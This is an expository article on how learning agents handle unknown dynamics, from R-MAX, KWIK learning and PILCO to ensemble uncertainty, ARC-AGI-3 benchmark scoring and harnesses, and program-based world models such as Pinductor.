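The sum runs over the possible next situations s′. P is the probability of each one, averaged over the belief, and b′ is the belief after a Bayesian update on s′. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A brake test brings no immediate reward, but it leads to beliefs that let the car choose better. The equation already includes the higher values of those beliefs, so it needs no separate bonus for curiosity.

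Solving the equation exactly is feasible only for tiny problems. With three actions and three possible observations after each, ten steps produce 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, histories, and the planner must choose an action after each one. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) approximates the answer by running many simulations. Each simulation draws one set of dynamics from the current belief and keeps it throughout, which avoids applying Bayes' rule repeatedly. The result approaches the best possible policy as the number of simulations grows without limit. Sullivan and colleagues use a cruder approximation, comparing seven changes in torque and looking only one step ahead.

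### Learning to adapt in half a second

A robot that has begun to slip has no time for a long search. Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, developed for a four-legged robot weighing 12 kg, does the expensive work beforehand in simulation. Training has two phases:

1. The simulator reveals 17 facts about the surroundings and the robot's own body, including ground friction, payload and the strength of each of 12 motors. One neural network compresses these into eight numbers, and a second uses the eight numbers to choose the robot's movements. The two networks learn together by trial and error.
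2. A third network learns to predict the eight numbers from the last half second of the robot's states and actions. This is possible because the difference between the movement the robot commands and the movement it makes depends on things like load and friction.

On the real robot, only the third network's estimate is available. It updates ten times a second, and the movement network acts a hundred times a second, using the latest estimate.

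In simulated tests with changing conditions, the method succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, close to the 76.2% of a robot given the true eight numbers. A single policy trained to cope with every condition without estimating anything succeeded in 62.4%, and estimating the 17 physical values directly succeeded in 56.5%. Kumar and colleagues point out that different physical values can have the same effect on what the robot observes, as a heavier load and weaker motors might. The robot can't tell such values apart from its observations, but it doesn't need to if they require the same movements. In physical tests, the robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs.

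Later work has qualified the case against estimating physical values. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) estimates only payload and the range and strength of each joint, and its estimates settle within about 0.4 seconds of a change. In simulation, robots using physical estimates and robots using compressed ones both performed nearly as well as a robot given the true values. Both generally beat a network that maps a history of movements straight to actions, the approach of *LocoFormer* (2025). With fewer unknowns, one is less likely to be mistaken for another. Li and colleagues varied ground friction in training but did not estimate it, so their results do not show whether estimating grip directly would work.

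*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) adapts more slowly and more thoroughly. It uses about 30 minutes of real movement for each task to correct a learned model of the dynamics, then retrains the policy in that model. The table compares the real-robot results of the two newer methods.

| Method | Condition | Success with adaptation | Success without | Trials per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2.5 kg payload | 70% | 30% | 10 |
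| Li and colleagues | 5 kg payload | 50% | 0% | 10 |
| Li and colleagues | One leg limited to 0.3 of its normal range | 80% | 20% | 10 |
| Li and colleagues | One leg limited to 0.1 of its normal range | 30% | 0% | 10 |
| *Beyond Domain Randomization* | 15 kg payload | 80% | 0% | 5 |
| Beyond Domain Randomization | Oiled ground | 100% | 0% | 5 |

Adaptation helped in every condition, but each condition had five or ten trials, so the percentages are rough. Li and colleagues' abstract describes stable walking with a 5 kg payload, although half of the trials with that payload failed.

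A parameter can also change while a system is estimating it. *LLA-MPPI* (2026) tested a legged robot on a slope that became more slippery and found that the error in the friction estimate was lowest when the robot used a medium length of history. Short histories were noisy, and long ones included data from before the change. A car's filter can have the same problem with old data after hours on a dry road, when nearly all its guesses agree. Sullivan and colleagues reset the filter to its original wide spread of guesses whenever the rain sensor detects a change.

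### When the equation is wrong

All these estimates depend on the rule having the right form. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) shows that when the form is wrong, more data can make an estimate more certain without making it correct. In its example, a machine turns effort x into work y, and an engineer fits the equation y = βx. The true value of β is 0.65, but the equation ignores friction, which makes the machine less efficient at high effort. With 11 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the estimate is 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 measurements, it is 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012. The true value is three standard deviations from the first estimate and more than six from the second. Unlimited data would give an estimate of 0.565 with no uncertainty.

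The braking formula can fail in the same way because it assumes level ground. Suppose a car on a wet road with a grip of 0.5 makes test stops on a 5% uphill slope. Gravity helps it to stop, so the formula gives a grip of about 0.55, and more stops on the same hill only narrow the error bars around that figure. The car then predicts that it can stop from 20 m/s in 37 m, but on a 5% downhill slope it needs 45 m.

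Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, measured this kind of overconfidence in simulated driving. A filter's one-standard-deviation range should contain the true grip about 68% of the time. The range contained it 29% to 38% of the time for filters that estimated the car's motion and the grip together, and only 8% or 9% of the time for filters that estimated them in sequence. For versions that ignored moments of low slip, the figure was 88% to 90%, so their ranges were, if anything, too wide. This suggests that much of the overconfidence came from treating gentle driving as evidence about grip. However, the filters also used simplified tyre formulas, and Ojala did not test how much those contributed.

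A parameter estimate that changes with the range of the data is a warning sign that the equation is incomplete. In O'Hagan's machine example, β is supposed to be constant, but its estimate is 0.605 from efforts up to 2 and 0.529 from efforts between 2 and 6. Another warning sign is a pattern in the errors that remain after fitting. When these errors vary smoothly with the test conditions, *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term, an unknown function that represents whatever the equation leaves out.

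The extra term makes the estimate less certain but doesn't necessarily make it right. For any value of β, some discrepancy function fits the data perfectly, so even unlimited measurements can't separate β from the discrepancy. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) recovered the true value only by adding realistic knowledge about the discrepancy, such as that the losses are zero at zero effort and grow with effort. Correcting the grip estimate for the car on the hill also requires added knowledge. If the designers suspect that slope matters, they can add a tilt sensor and one more term to the formula, and the same practice stops will then give a grip of 0.5.

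## Unknown dynamics: a learner that marks which transitions it knows

The car had an equation for braking and lacked only the value for grip. Without an equation, a learner has to estimate the whole table of dynamics, P(s′ | s, a), by trying each action in each state and counting where it ends up. Some estimates will come from thousands of trials and others from one or none, so the learner needs a way to tell which are reliable enough to plan with. R-MAX, an algorithm from Brafman and Tennenholtz's *R-max* (2002), labels each state-action pair "unknown" until the learner has tried it m times, and "known" from then on. While a pair is unknown, the learner plans as though it gave the highest possible reward.

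### R-MAX in a corridor of three cells

Suppose a robot is in a row of three cells, A, B and C, with a wall at each end. It can push left or right. The floor is slippery, so a push towards a neighbouring cell moves the robot there 80% of the time and otherwise leaves it where it was. Pushing right in C presses the robot against a charging point and earns 9 points. Every other push earns nothing. The robot can tell which cell it is in, and it knows that no push earns more than 10 points, but it has to discover the rest.

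R-MAX adds an imaginary state to the robot's model. Every unknown pair leads there with certainty and pays 10 points, and so does every later push in the imaginary state. The robot then repeats four steps:

1. Find the plan with the highest predicted total reward over the next T steps.
2. Follow it for T steps, or until a pair becomes known.
3. After each push, record the cell reached and the reward.
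4. Once a pair has m records, mark it known and replace the imaginary outcome with the observed frequencies.

The table follows one run with T = 10 and m = 5. The robot starts in B and pushes right whenever two plans tie. For simplicity, it enters a pair's reward only when the pair becomes known, but the published algorithm enters it after the first visit.

| Steps | What the robot does | Reason | Result |
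|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pushes right in B and reaches C | Both pushes in B are unknown, so they tie | One visit to "right in B" |
| 2–6 | Pushes right in C five times | Both pushes in C are unknown, so they tie | "Right in C" becomes known: it stays in C and pays 9 |
| 7–14 | Pushes left whenever it is in C and right whenever it is in B | In C, the unknown push promises 10 points a step and the known one 9 | "Left in C" becomes known: it reached B four times in five |
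| 15 | Pushes right in B and reaches C | Both pushes in B are still unknown | "Right in B" becomes known: it reached C five times in five |
| 16 onwards | Pushes right in C | See below | No further changes |

At step 16, the nearest unknown pair is "left in B". Staying in C for ten steps earns 90 points. Heading for B gives the robot an 80% chance of arriving with nine steps left at 10 points each, and a 20% chance of still being in C with nine steps left at 9 points each. The expected total is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 81 = 88.2 points, so the robot stays in C for good. It has found the best policy without learning anything about A. With T = 20, the predicted total would be about 187 points for leaving and 180 for staying, so the robot would head for B.

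### How many visits are enough

Five visits led the robot to conclude that a push right in B always works, when it really works 80% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality gives a safer number. If an event has probability p, and p̂ is the fraction of m independent visits on which it happened, then

> P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

To keep the right-hand side at or below δ, the learner needs

> m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

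For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, and m must be at least ln(40)/0.005 = 737.8, or 738 visits. Halving the error bound at the same confidence increases m to 2,952, while raising the confidence to 99% with the original error bound increases it only to 1,060.

Those 738 visits are enough to estimate only one probability. The corridor's table has 18 (three cells, two pushes and three possible next cells), and estimating all of them accurately with 95% confidence takes 1,316 visits to each pair of cell and push. The office building, with ten doors and five actions, has 5,120 pairs of state and action. Even 738 visits to each pair would total almost 3.8 million, which would take about seven years at one visit a minute.

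### The guarantee and its conditions

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, R-MAX achieves an average reward within 2ε of the best among policies whose average reward settles to within ε of its long-run value in T steps. The number of steps R-MAX needs is polynomial in the number of states N, the number of actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, had already shown that some dependence on the settling time T is unavoidable. If pushing left in A gave 10 points, the robot with T = 10 would never find out, and the theorem would still hold, because the trip from C takes too long for a ten-step average to show the benefit.

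The proof depends on the optimism. Suppose for simplicity that the model is exactly right about the known pairs. It then differs from the real corridor only in giving the maximum reward after an unknown pair, so it never undervalues the best policy. If the robot's real average reward falls short of the best by α, the model must have overestimated the robot's plan by at least α, which can happen only on runs that reach an unknown pair. The model overestimates each such run by at most the maximum reward, R_max, so the chance of reaching an unknown pair is at least α/R_max. For a shortfall of 1 point and a maximum of 10, that is at least one chance in ten every T steps. Unknown pairs can be visited only a finite number of times before they become known, so the robot cannot keep falling short for long. It also never has to decide whether to explore or collect reward, a choice that Kearns and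 Singh's earlier algorithm, E³, makes explicitly.

The theorem requires the agent to have a finite list of states and always recognise which one it is in, whereas a player of an unfamiliar game first has to work out which states matter. The agent must also know the maximum reward, although Brafman and Tennenholtz believe this condition could be dropped. It doesn't need to know T, because it can try 1, 2, 3 and so on. The dynamics must stay fixed, because the agent never changes a known pair back to unknown. If someone dries the floor, the robot goes on planning with the old frequencies, much as the softbot trusted a directory listing after a colleague had added a file.

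The proof also requires a very large number of visits. Brafman and Tennenholtz's value for m grows with (4NTR_max/ε)³, which for the corridor and an ε of 1 point is 1,200³, or about 1.7 billion visits to each pair. Hoeffding's inequality reaches the same accuracy in about 5 million visits, so part of this is because the proof's bound is looser than necessary. Brafman and Tennenholtz doubt that polynomial time is a useful guarantee in practice, because the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of variables. Running R-MAX on a real robot requires a much smaller m, so the proof's guarantee no longer applies.

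### Accurate, or "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) separated the labelling from the rest of R-MAX and defined it as its own kind of learning. A "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learner receives a series of inputs, which an adversary may choose. For each input, it must either give an answer within ε of the truth or say "I don't know". When it says "I don't know", it then sees an observation of the right answer, which may be noisy. A run fails if any answer is inaccurate, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The number of times the learner may say "I don't know" also has a fixed limit, ideally polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem, because otherwise a learner could succeed by never answering.

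In their example, an agent chooses among three paths. Each stretch of path has three features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, with weights the agent doesn't know. The agent takes the middle path, for a total cost of 13, and learns that a stretch with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1. An ordinary regression might produce weights of 1, 1 and 1. These weights fit everything the agent has seen so far and predict a cost of 14 for each of the other two paths, so the agent would take the middle path forever.

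A KWIK learner works out which costs the data determine. A stretch with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 3 − 1 = 2, so the bottom path costs 14. The data don't determine the cost of (0, 0, 1), which lies on the top path, so the learner outputs "I don't know". If the agent then treats that cost as zero, in the spirit of R-MAX, it tries the top path and finds it costs only 12. With three features, the learner needs to output "I don't know" at most three times.

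Li, Littman and Walsh show that a learner that knows which variables affect which can learn each part of the dynamics separately, which can greatly reduce the counting it has to do. If the ten office doors move independently, each minute gives evidence about all ten, and 738 visits for each door position and action could take as few as 7,380 minutes, or about five days.

Refusing to guess can also leave many questions unanswered. Suppose the answer is "yes" only when every condition on an unknown list holds, and the list draws on n yes-or-no variables. A learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. For 40 variables, those figures are 41 mistakes and roughly a million refusals.

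KWIK learning also assumes realizability, meaning that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. If it isn't, the learner still says "I don't know" only a limited number of times, but its answers may be inaccurate. A robot that treats the doors as independent will therefore stop saying "I don't know" within that limit, even if a night guard is shutting them one after another. Li, Littman and Walsh left this case as an open problem.

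### Learning to swing up a pole

Counting visits fails when the state is continuous, because a robot almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. For any input, it gives a predicted value and a standard deviation, which grows with distance from the data and replaces the visit count. The process also estimates a length scale from the data, which is roughly the distance over which the function changes noticeably. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 far from any data and the process has one noise-free observation. With the usual squared-exponential formula, the standard deviation is 0.10 at a tenth of a length scale from that observation, 0.80 at one length scale and almost exactly 1 at three.

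*PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) uses this to teach a controller to swing up a pendulum hanging from a cart and balance it upright. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pendulum's angle and rate of turn. PILCO first applies random forces to the cart and fits a Gaussian process to the resulting changes in state. It then predicts a whole trial under a candidate policy, feeding the spread of possible states at each step into the next, and adjusts the policy's 305 parameters to reduce the expected cost. It runs the new policy on the real cart, adds the resulting data, and repeats the process.

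PILCO learned the task from 17.5 seconds of experience with the real cart, at most a tenth of what any earlier method in Deisenroth and Rasmussen's comparison needed. In a simulated test, they removed the standard deviations from the Gaussian process's predictions, and PILCO failed to learn. None of the early data came from near the upright position, so the model's predictions there were useless, but the planner treated them as certain.

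Far from the goal, PILCO's cost function has an effect similar to giving unknown states the maximum reward, although PILCO has no such rule. The cost is 1 − exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance from the target and σ sets the width of the target area. In one dimension with σ = 1, a prediction of d = 3 with no uncertainty has a cost of almost exactly 1. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 2, the outcome might be near the target, so the expected cost falls to 0.88. At the target itself, the same uncertainty raises the expected cost from 0 to 0.67. PILCO therefore favours uncertain outcomes when the pole hangs down and avoids them once it is upright.

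### Disagreement among networks

A Gaussian process needs a matrix with a row for every data point, which becomes slow with large data sets. The common alternative is an ensemble, several neural networks trained on the same problem from different random starting points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual measure of their disagreement,

> u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

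where f_m is the prediction of network m and μ is the average of all M. If five networks predict a position of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 m, u is 0.004. If they predict 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 m, the average is the same but u is 0.32.

*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes a version in which each network also predicts a spread of outcomes, so that disagreement between the networks reflects a lack of data rather than chance. With enough data, all five would agree that a push in the corridor works 80% of the time, but the total spread of their predictions would remain above zero because the push would still sometimes fail. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when some states are noisier than others, the total spread mixes noise with ignorance, so an agent that seeks out a high total spread could return to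 a slippery patch indefinitely.

An agent that can gather new data may treat disagreement as a bonus, like the 10 points in the corridor. An agent that trains only on old recordings usually subtracts disagreement from the reward, because it can't check surprising predictions and because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns, a policy will find and exploit any model errors that favour it. Both uses require disagreement to be high where the model is wrong, and subtraction also requires the size of the disagreement to be about right.

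Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested both properties on a published ensemble of five networks that models a four-legged robot. The networks' disagreement ranked the model's errors well over 100 predicted steps, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the true value lay within one standard deviation of the prediction only 16% of the time after one step and 4.6% over 100 steps, instead of the expected 68%. The five networks share most of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The released code also feeds their average prediction back to all of them at every step, which stops small differences from building up. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the 4.6% rose to 33%.

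No single factor can correct the standard deviation, because it was too small by a factor of 6.6 at one step and 42 over 368 steps. With a separate factor for each prediction length, the one-standard-deviation range contained close to the expected 68% of true values, but at 100 steps the two-standard-deviation range contained only 84% instead of 95%. Singh used one robot and one data set and trained no policy, so the effect on the robot's behaviour is unknown.

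Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that disagreement ranked errors well near the training data but less well farther from it, where a learner most needs the warning. Adding a measure of distance from the training data made the ranking worse on new tasks. Good reward predictions don't reliably indicate good dynamics predictions either. Among five sizes of one released model, the largest had some of the best reward predictions but the worst predictions of how the simulated body would move, and its performance collapsed.

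*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found a further problem in models that compress images into an internal state and predict how it changes. When such a model started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions tended to drift towards familiar ones, whether or not the real environment did. Disagreement then fell while the predictions stayed wrong, and the model could overestimate the reward if the familiar states had high rewards. R-MAX can't make this mistake, because it counts only visits to states the agent actually reached.

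### States with no way back

Optimism is dangerous when some mistakes are permanent. Suppose pushing left in A sends the robot down a flight of stairs to a cell D, where every push earns no points and none leads back up. Before the robot has tried that push, R-MAX predicts that it will lead to 10 points a step, so a robot with a long enough horizon will go to A and fall. It can't return to A after the first fall, so it never reaches the 738th try.

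The theorem allows this. Brafman and Tennenholtz define a policy's value as its average reward from the worst starting state, which is now D, so the theorem guarantees an average of only about zero. They defend the definition by arguing that a learner with no prior knowledge can't tell that an action is good without trying the alternatives, and can only do that in states it visits many times. In their view, the results are mainly of interest where every state can be reached from every other. PILCO's simulated unicycle met that condition through resets. It learned to balance in about 20 trials. The first five were random and ended quickly because the unicycle hit the ground. Zhu points out that real environments may not be easy to reset.

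Researchers in safe exploration argue that an agent should take only actions whose results it can predict. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits its model's simulated runs to a "sufficiently certain" set of states and actions, and uses the model to learn a filter meant to block unsafe actions. The set depends on ensemble uncertainty, with thresholds chosen by rules of thumb. Singh's results suggest that such thresholds need checking against real errors, since an ensemble can be confident and wrong.

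Even with a perfect filter, a robot that avoids every uncertain push never learns what those pushes do. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left, and pushing left in A either earns 10 points a step or leads to the stairs. Staying in C earns 9,000 points in total. If falling loses only the remaining reward, the push is worth trying when the chance of stairs is below 10%. If the fall also wrecks the robot, a further loss of 20,000 points, the limit drops to about 3%. A robot that always refuses gives up 1,000 points whenever there are no stairs.

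The robot can't learn from visits to B and C how likely the stairs are, so it needs information from elsewhere, such as a camera that recognises steps or a person who knows the building. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, by Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, combines KWIK-style learning with a teacher's demonstrations, so the agent doesn't have to discover everything by trial. A demonstration gives the robot a safe route to C. But if the teacher never enters A, the robot can't tell whether the teacher was avoiding the stairs or had no reason to go there.

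## Learning the rules of unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

The robot in the corridor always knew which of its world's three cells it was in. Someone who starts an unfamiliar video game sees only a picture, and has to work out which parts of it matter before they can learn how those parts change. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) made up of 135 such games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial AI models and another 55 for a competition.

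### What the player sees and can do

At each turn the player receives a frame, which is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours, or a short series of frames if something on the screen is moving. The player then takes one action. Depending on the game, this can be a press of one of up to five keys, an undo, or a click on any cell. Nothing changes between turns, so the player can take any amount of time to think. A language model receives the frames as text, with a short prompt stating only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

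The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only what psychologists call core knowledge, for example that objects persist, that they can fall or bounce, and that some of them pursue goals. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

The same actions always produce the same frames, so a player can learn what an action does in a given state from one try, instead of the hundreds that a slippery floor requires. But a grid of this size allows 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ different frames, a number with 4,933 digits, so a player that learns each frame separately will almost never see one it knows. Some entrants in a 2025 preview competition still tried something close to this. Blind Squirrel, which came second with 6.71%, built a graph of the frames it had seen. The winner,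 StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% with a neural network that predicted which actions would change the frame. Both searched widely and relied on chance to find a winning combination.

### Working out one game

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis by ARC Prize, describes the game tu93 as a maze with guards and moving patrols. The moves and colours below are invented to show what a new player has to infer.

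Suppose the first frame shows some corridors, a yellow block and a white cell. The player presses one key and the yellow block moves up, then presses another and it moves down. The yellow block is therefore probably the player's own piece, and the player now knows what two of the actions do.

On a later level, a blue block also moves after every key press. The player presses "up" twice and "down" once. The yellow block goes up, up and down, while the blue one goes left all three times. Only the yellow block's movement depends on the key, so the blue one must be a patrol. The player may have to let the two blocks meet to learn what happens, and it could lose the level by doing so.

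The goal is harder to infer, because the only evidence is that a level ends. Suppose a level ends when the yellow block reaches the white cell after passing a guard. The player may have won by reaching the cell, by getting past the guard or by doing both in that order. A quick test is to go straight to the white cell on the next level. If the level doesn't end, the player has to get past the guard to win.

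A player can complete its first level by luck. In ls20, another public game, random actions complete the first level once in 355 attempts. On later levels, the developers allow random actions to succeed at most once in 10,000 attempts.

Other games have no piece to find. In s5i5, the player clicks on controls that lengthen, shorten or rotate coloured mechanisms, and has to discover which of the 4,096 cells are controls and what each one does. OpenAI's model recorded three controls as `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)`. This appears to mean that clicking on (39,4) shortens the colour 9 mechanism and clicking on (59,11) lengthens the colour 14 mechanism.

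### Scoring against human players

The benchmark rewards players that need few actions. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the AI takes a actions, then

> level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25% for the level, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%. On the official leaderboard, the foundation stops a run when it reaches five times the human count. Only actions in the game count, so thinking does not lower the score. The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the square after the cap, which would allow a score of 132%, but the text gives the maximum as 115%. *Schema* (2026), which tests program-writing agents on the public games, also uses 115%.

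Later levels count for more. The first level has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on, so the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. An AI that takes as many actions as people do on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. If it takes twice as many, it scores 7%. Finishing early levels in fewer actions can't make up for unfinished ones, because a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

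To find h, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco and gave them no instructions. Ten people tried each candidate game, usually for no more than 20 minutes. For each level, h is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number finished.

A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of its ten players finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore follows from how it chose them, and as many as eight of the ten players may have failed a given game. People who failed a level also don't affect its h, so an AI that scores 100% performs like a typical successful player, and an average player would score less. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average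 tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate uses the official game logs.

### Scores from March to September 2026

A harness is the software that passes a game's frames to a model and the model's actions back to the game. It also determines how much of the earlier play the model can still access. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two kinds. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long conversations, a step known as compaction.

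| Date (2026) | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.16% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's own, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
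| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from the April revision of the foundation's paper and was the best result among the four models tested at release. It is so low that a model could score about the same by matching people on the first level of one in every ten six-level games and completing nothing else.

Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, cites the 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 and self-reports 99.95% for the same model in its own harness. An EconoTimes report from 28 October 2026 still gives the September figures for Astra. *AI #197*, by thezvi, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, so the Astra model in those figures is no longer OpenAI's newest.

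The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

### Where the record of a game is kept

Playing a game doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by its training. Whatever the model learns about tu93 during play has to be stored elsewhere, and the harness determines what storage is available.

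OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. If each cell takes one character, that limit holds at most 42 frames. In vc33, another public game, people need about 50 actions for level 6 alone, so a model could lose its first observations before finishing the level. The file-system softbot would have had a similar problem if someone had wiped its database after every command, because it would have had to keep rerunning `ls`.

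The two settings in the Provider Adapter only let the model keep more of what it has already worked out, and give it no hints about the game. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with its own notes in the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. The adapter's 99.9% score came from a lower effort setting, at which Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness. Because the adapter changes both settings at once, the published scores don't show how much each contributes.

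One odd result from ARC Prize fits this explanation. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort but 35.2% with reasoning switched off. This may be because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, some of which it can keep. ARC Prize does not test this. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

ARC Prize argues that a future general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness, and that a shared interface makes comparisons between companies fair. OpenAI replies that a test should use the settings that customers use. These positions are compatible if the question is how well a model learns a game, because each harness measures learning with a different kind of memory. This reasoning doesn't extend to a harness tuned to particular games, which can raise scores on some games without helping on others. With a harness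 from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another.

### Rules written as a program

Astra also played in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run code. For tu93, it first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added one for combat and one for the patrols. Another program, `sync_state.py`, compared its predictions with the actual frames.

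Researchers had already built systems that learn an environment's rules in this form. WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) uses a language model to write a program that predicts what each action will do, and revises it through interaction. PoE-World (Piriyakulkij and colleagues, 2025) combines many small programs by multiplying their predictions. WorldCoder requires the agent to see the whole state. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, removed that requirement with Pinductor, which works as follows on small grid worlds where the agent sees only a 3 × 3 patch:

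1. A language model reads ten recorded episodes, a description of the task and a code template that names the parts of a state, such as the grid and the agent's position. It writes functions for how an episode starts, what each action changes, what the agent then sees and what reward it gets.
2. Pinductor runs this program from ten guessed starting states, using the recorded actions. It favours the guesses whose predicted views look most like the recorded ones.
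3. The closeness of the match gives the program a score. The language model sees the score and the worst mismatches, and writes revised versions.
4. A planner uses one of the best programs to play three episodes, with more revisions after each.

Much of the performance comes from the revisions. In Lava, where the agent has to find the gap in a wall of lava, the language model's first program won 8% of episodes, compared with 83% for the full process.

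### Rules held in a neural network

DreamerV3 (Hafner and colleagues, 2025) stores the rules in the weights of a neural network. Like the models Berger and colleagues tested, it predicts changes in a compressed internal state, and it trains its policy on the predicted sequences. Zhu calls this a latent-space model, as opposed to one that predicts the observations themselves.

Six and colleagues let DreamerV3 play 1,000 episodes in each environment, while Pinductor had three. They also ran a version of DreamerV3 that started with the same recordings as Pinductor. The table shows the percentage of episodes won.

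| Environment | Pinductor | DreamerV3 with recordings | DreamerV3 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners: find the goal in an empty room | 83% | 97% | 100% |
| Lava: find the gap in a wall of lava | 83% | 39% | 0% |
| Unlock: fetch a key and open a door | 53% | 87% | 0% |
| Four rooms: find the goal in another room | 80% | 91% | 0% |
| Block: stack six blocks in order | 60% | 75% | 0% |

Pinductor needs far less data, but it starts with more information. Its language model was trained on text about doors, keys and lava, and the task description gives it a rough idea of what to expect. Without the description, Pinductor earned no reward in Lava and did worse than DreamerV3 with recordings in all four environments where Six and colleagues made this comparison. ARC-AGI-3 games also come without a description. The comparison with DreamerV3 is rough, because Six and colleagues used its smallest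 version and trained it only once without recordings and three times with them.

### Mistaking the player for scenery

Six and colleagues also tested how much a language model could infer from sequences of actions and observations alone. They gave it sequences from seven environments, with no task description, reward or meaningful class names, and asked it to describe what was there. It inferred the structure of the observations and the roles of the actions in every environment except Minesweeper. In most runs of Unlock, it also identified the key and the locked door.

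But it often mistook the agent's marker for part of the environment. In Four rooms it described the marker as a fixed object, a door or the goal, and in Corners it usually confused the agent with the goal. Restoring the real class names made no measurable difference. The confusion probably arises because the view moves with the agent, so the agent's marker stays in the same cell while everything else shifts. Looking for the thing that moves when a key is pressed worked in the maze, but it gives the wrong answer here.

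### How programs and networks go wrong

A program tends to get most of the environment exactly right and one rule completely wrong. In Block, a gripper moves along a row of three columns, and pushing it left at the left-hand edge does nothing. No one tried this in the recordings. In some of the programs, the gripper reappeared at the right-hand end instead, which fitted the recordings equally well.

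This mistake affected one-sixth of the 423,360 possible combinations of state and action. The wrong programs were used in 11 of the 30 test episodes, all of which earned nothing. These programs predicted that one push left would have the same effect as two pushes right, so the planner chose the shorter route and kept pushing against the edge. With exact programs, it won 95% of episodes. Playing did not reliably correct the mistake. Three runs that started with an exact program introduced the mistake in later revisions, and only one of them corrected it.

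R-MAX would have marked that push as unknown and tried it. A program doesn't mark unknowns, because it returns an answer for every state, whether or not the evidence covers it. Pinductor does tell the language model where its candidate programs disagree, but this doesn't affect the programs' scores. Whether a program is right also depends heavily on chance. When Six and colleagues sent the same request for a Block program 50 times, only 36% of the replies were exactly right.

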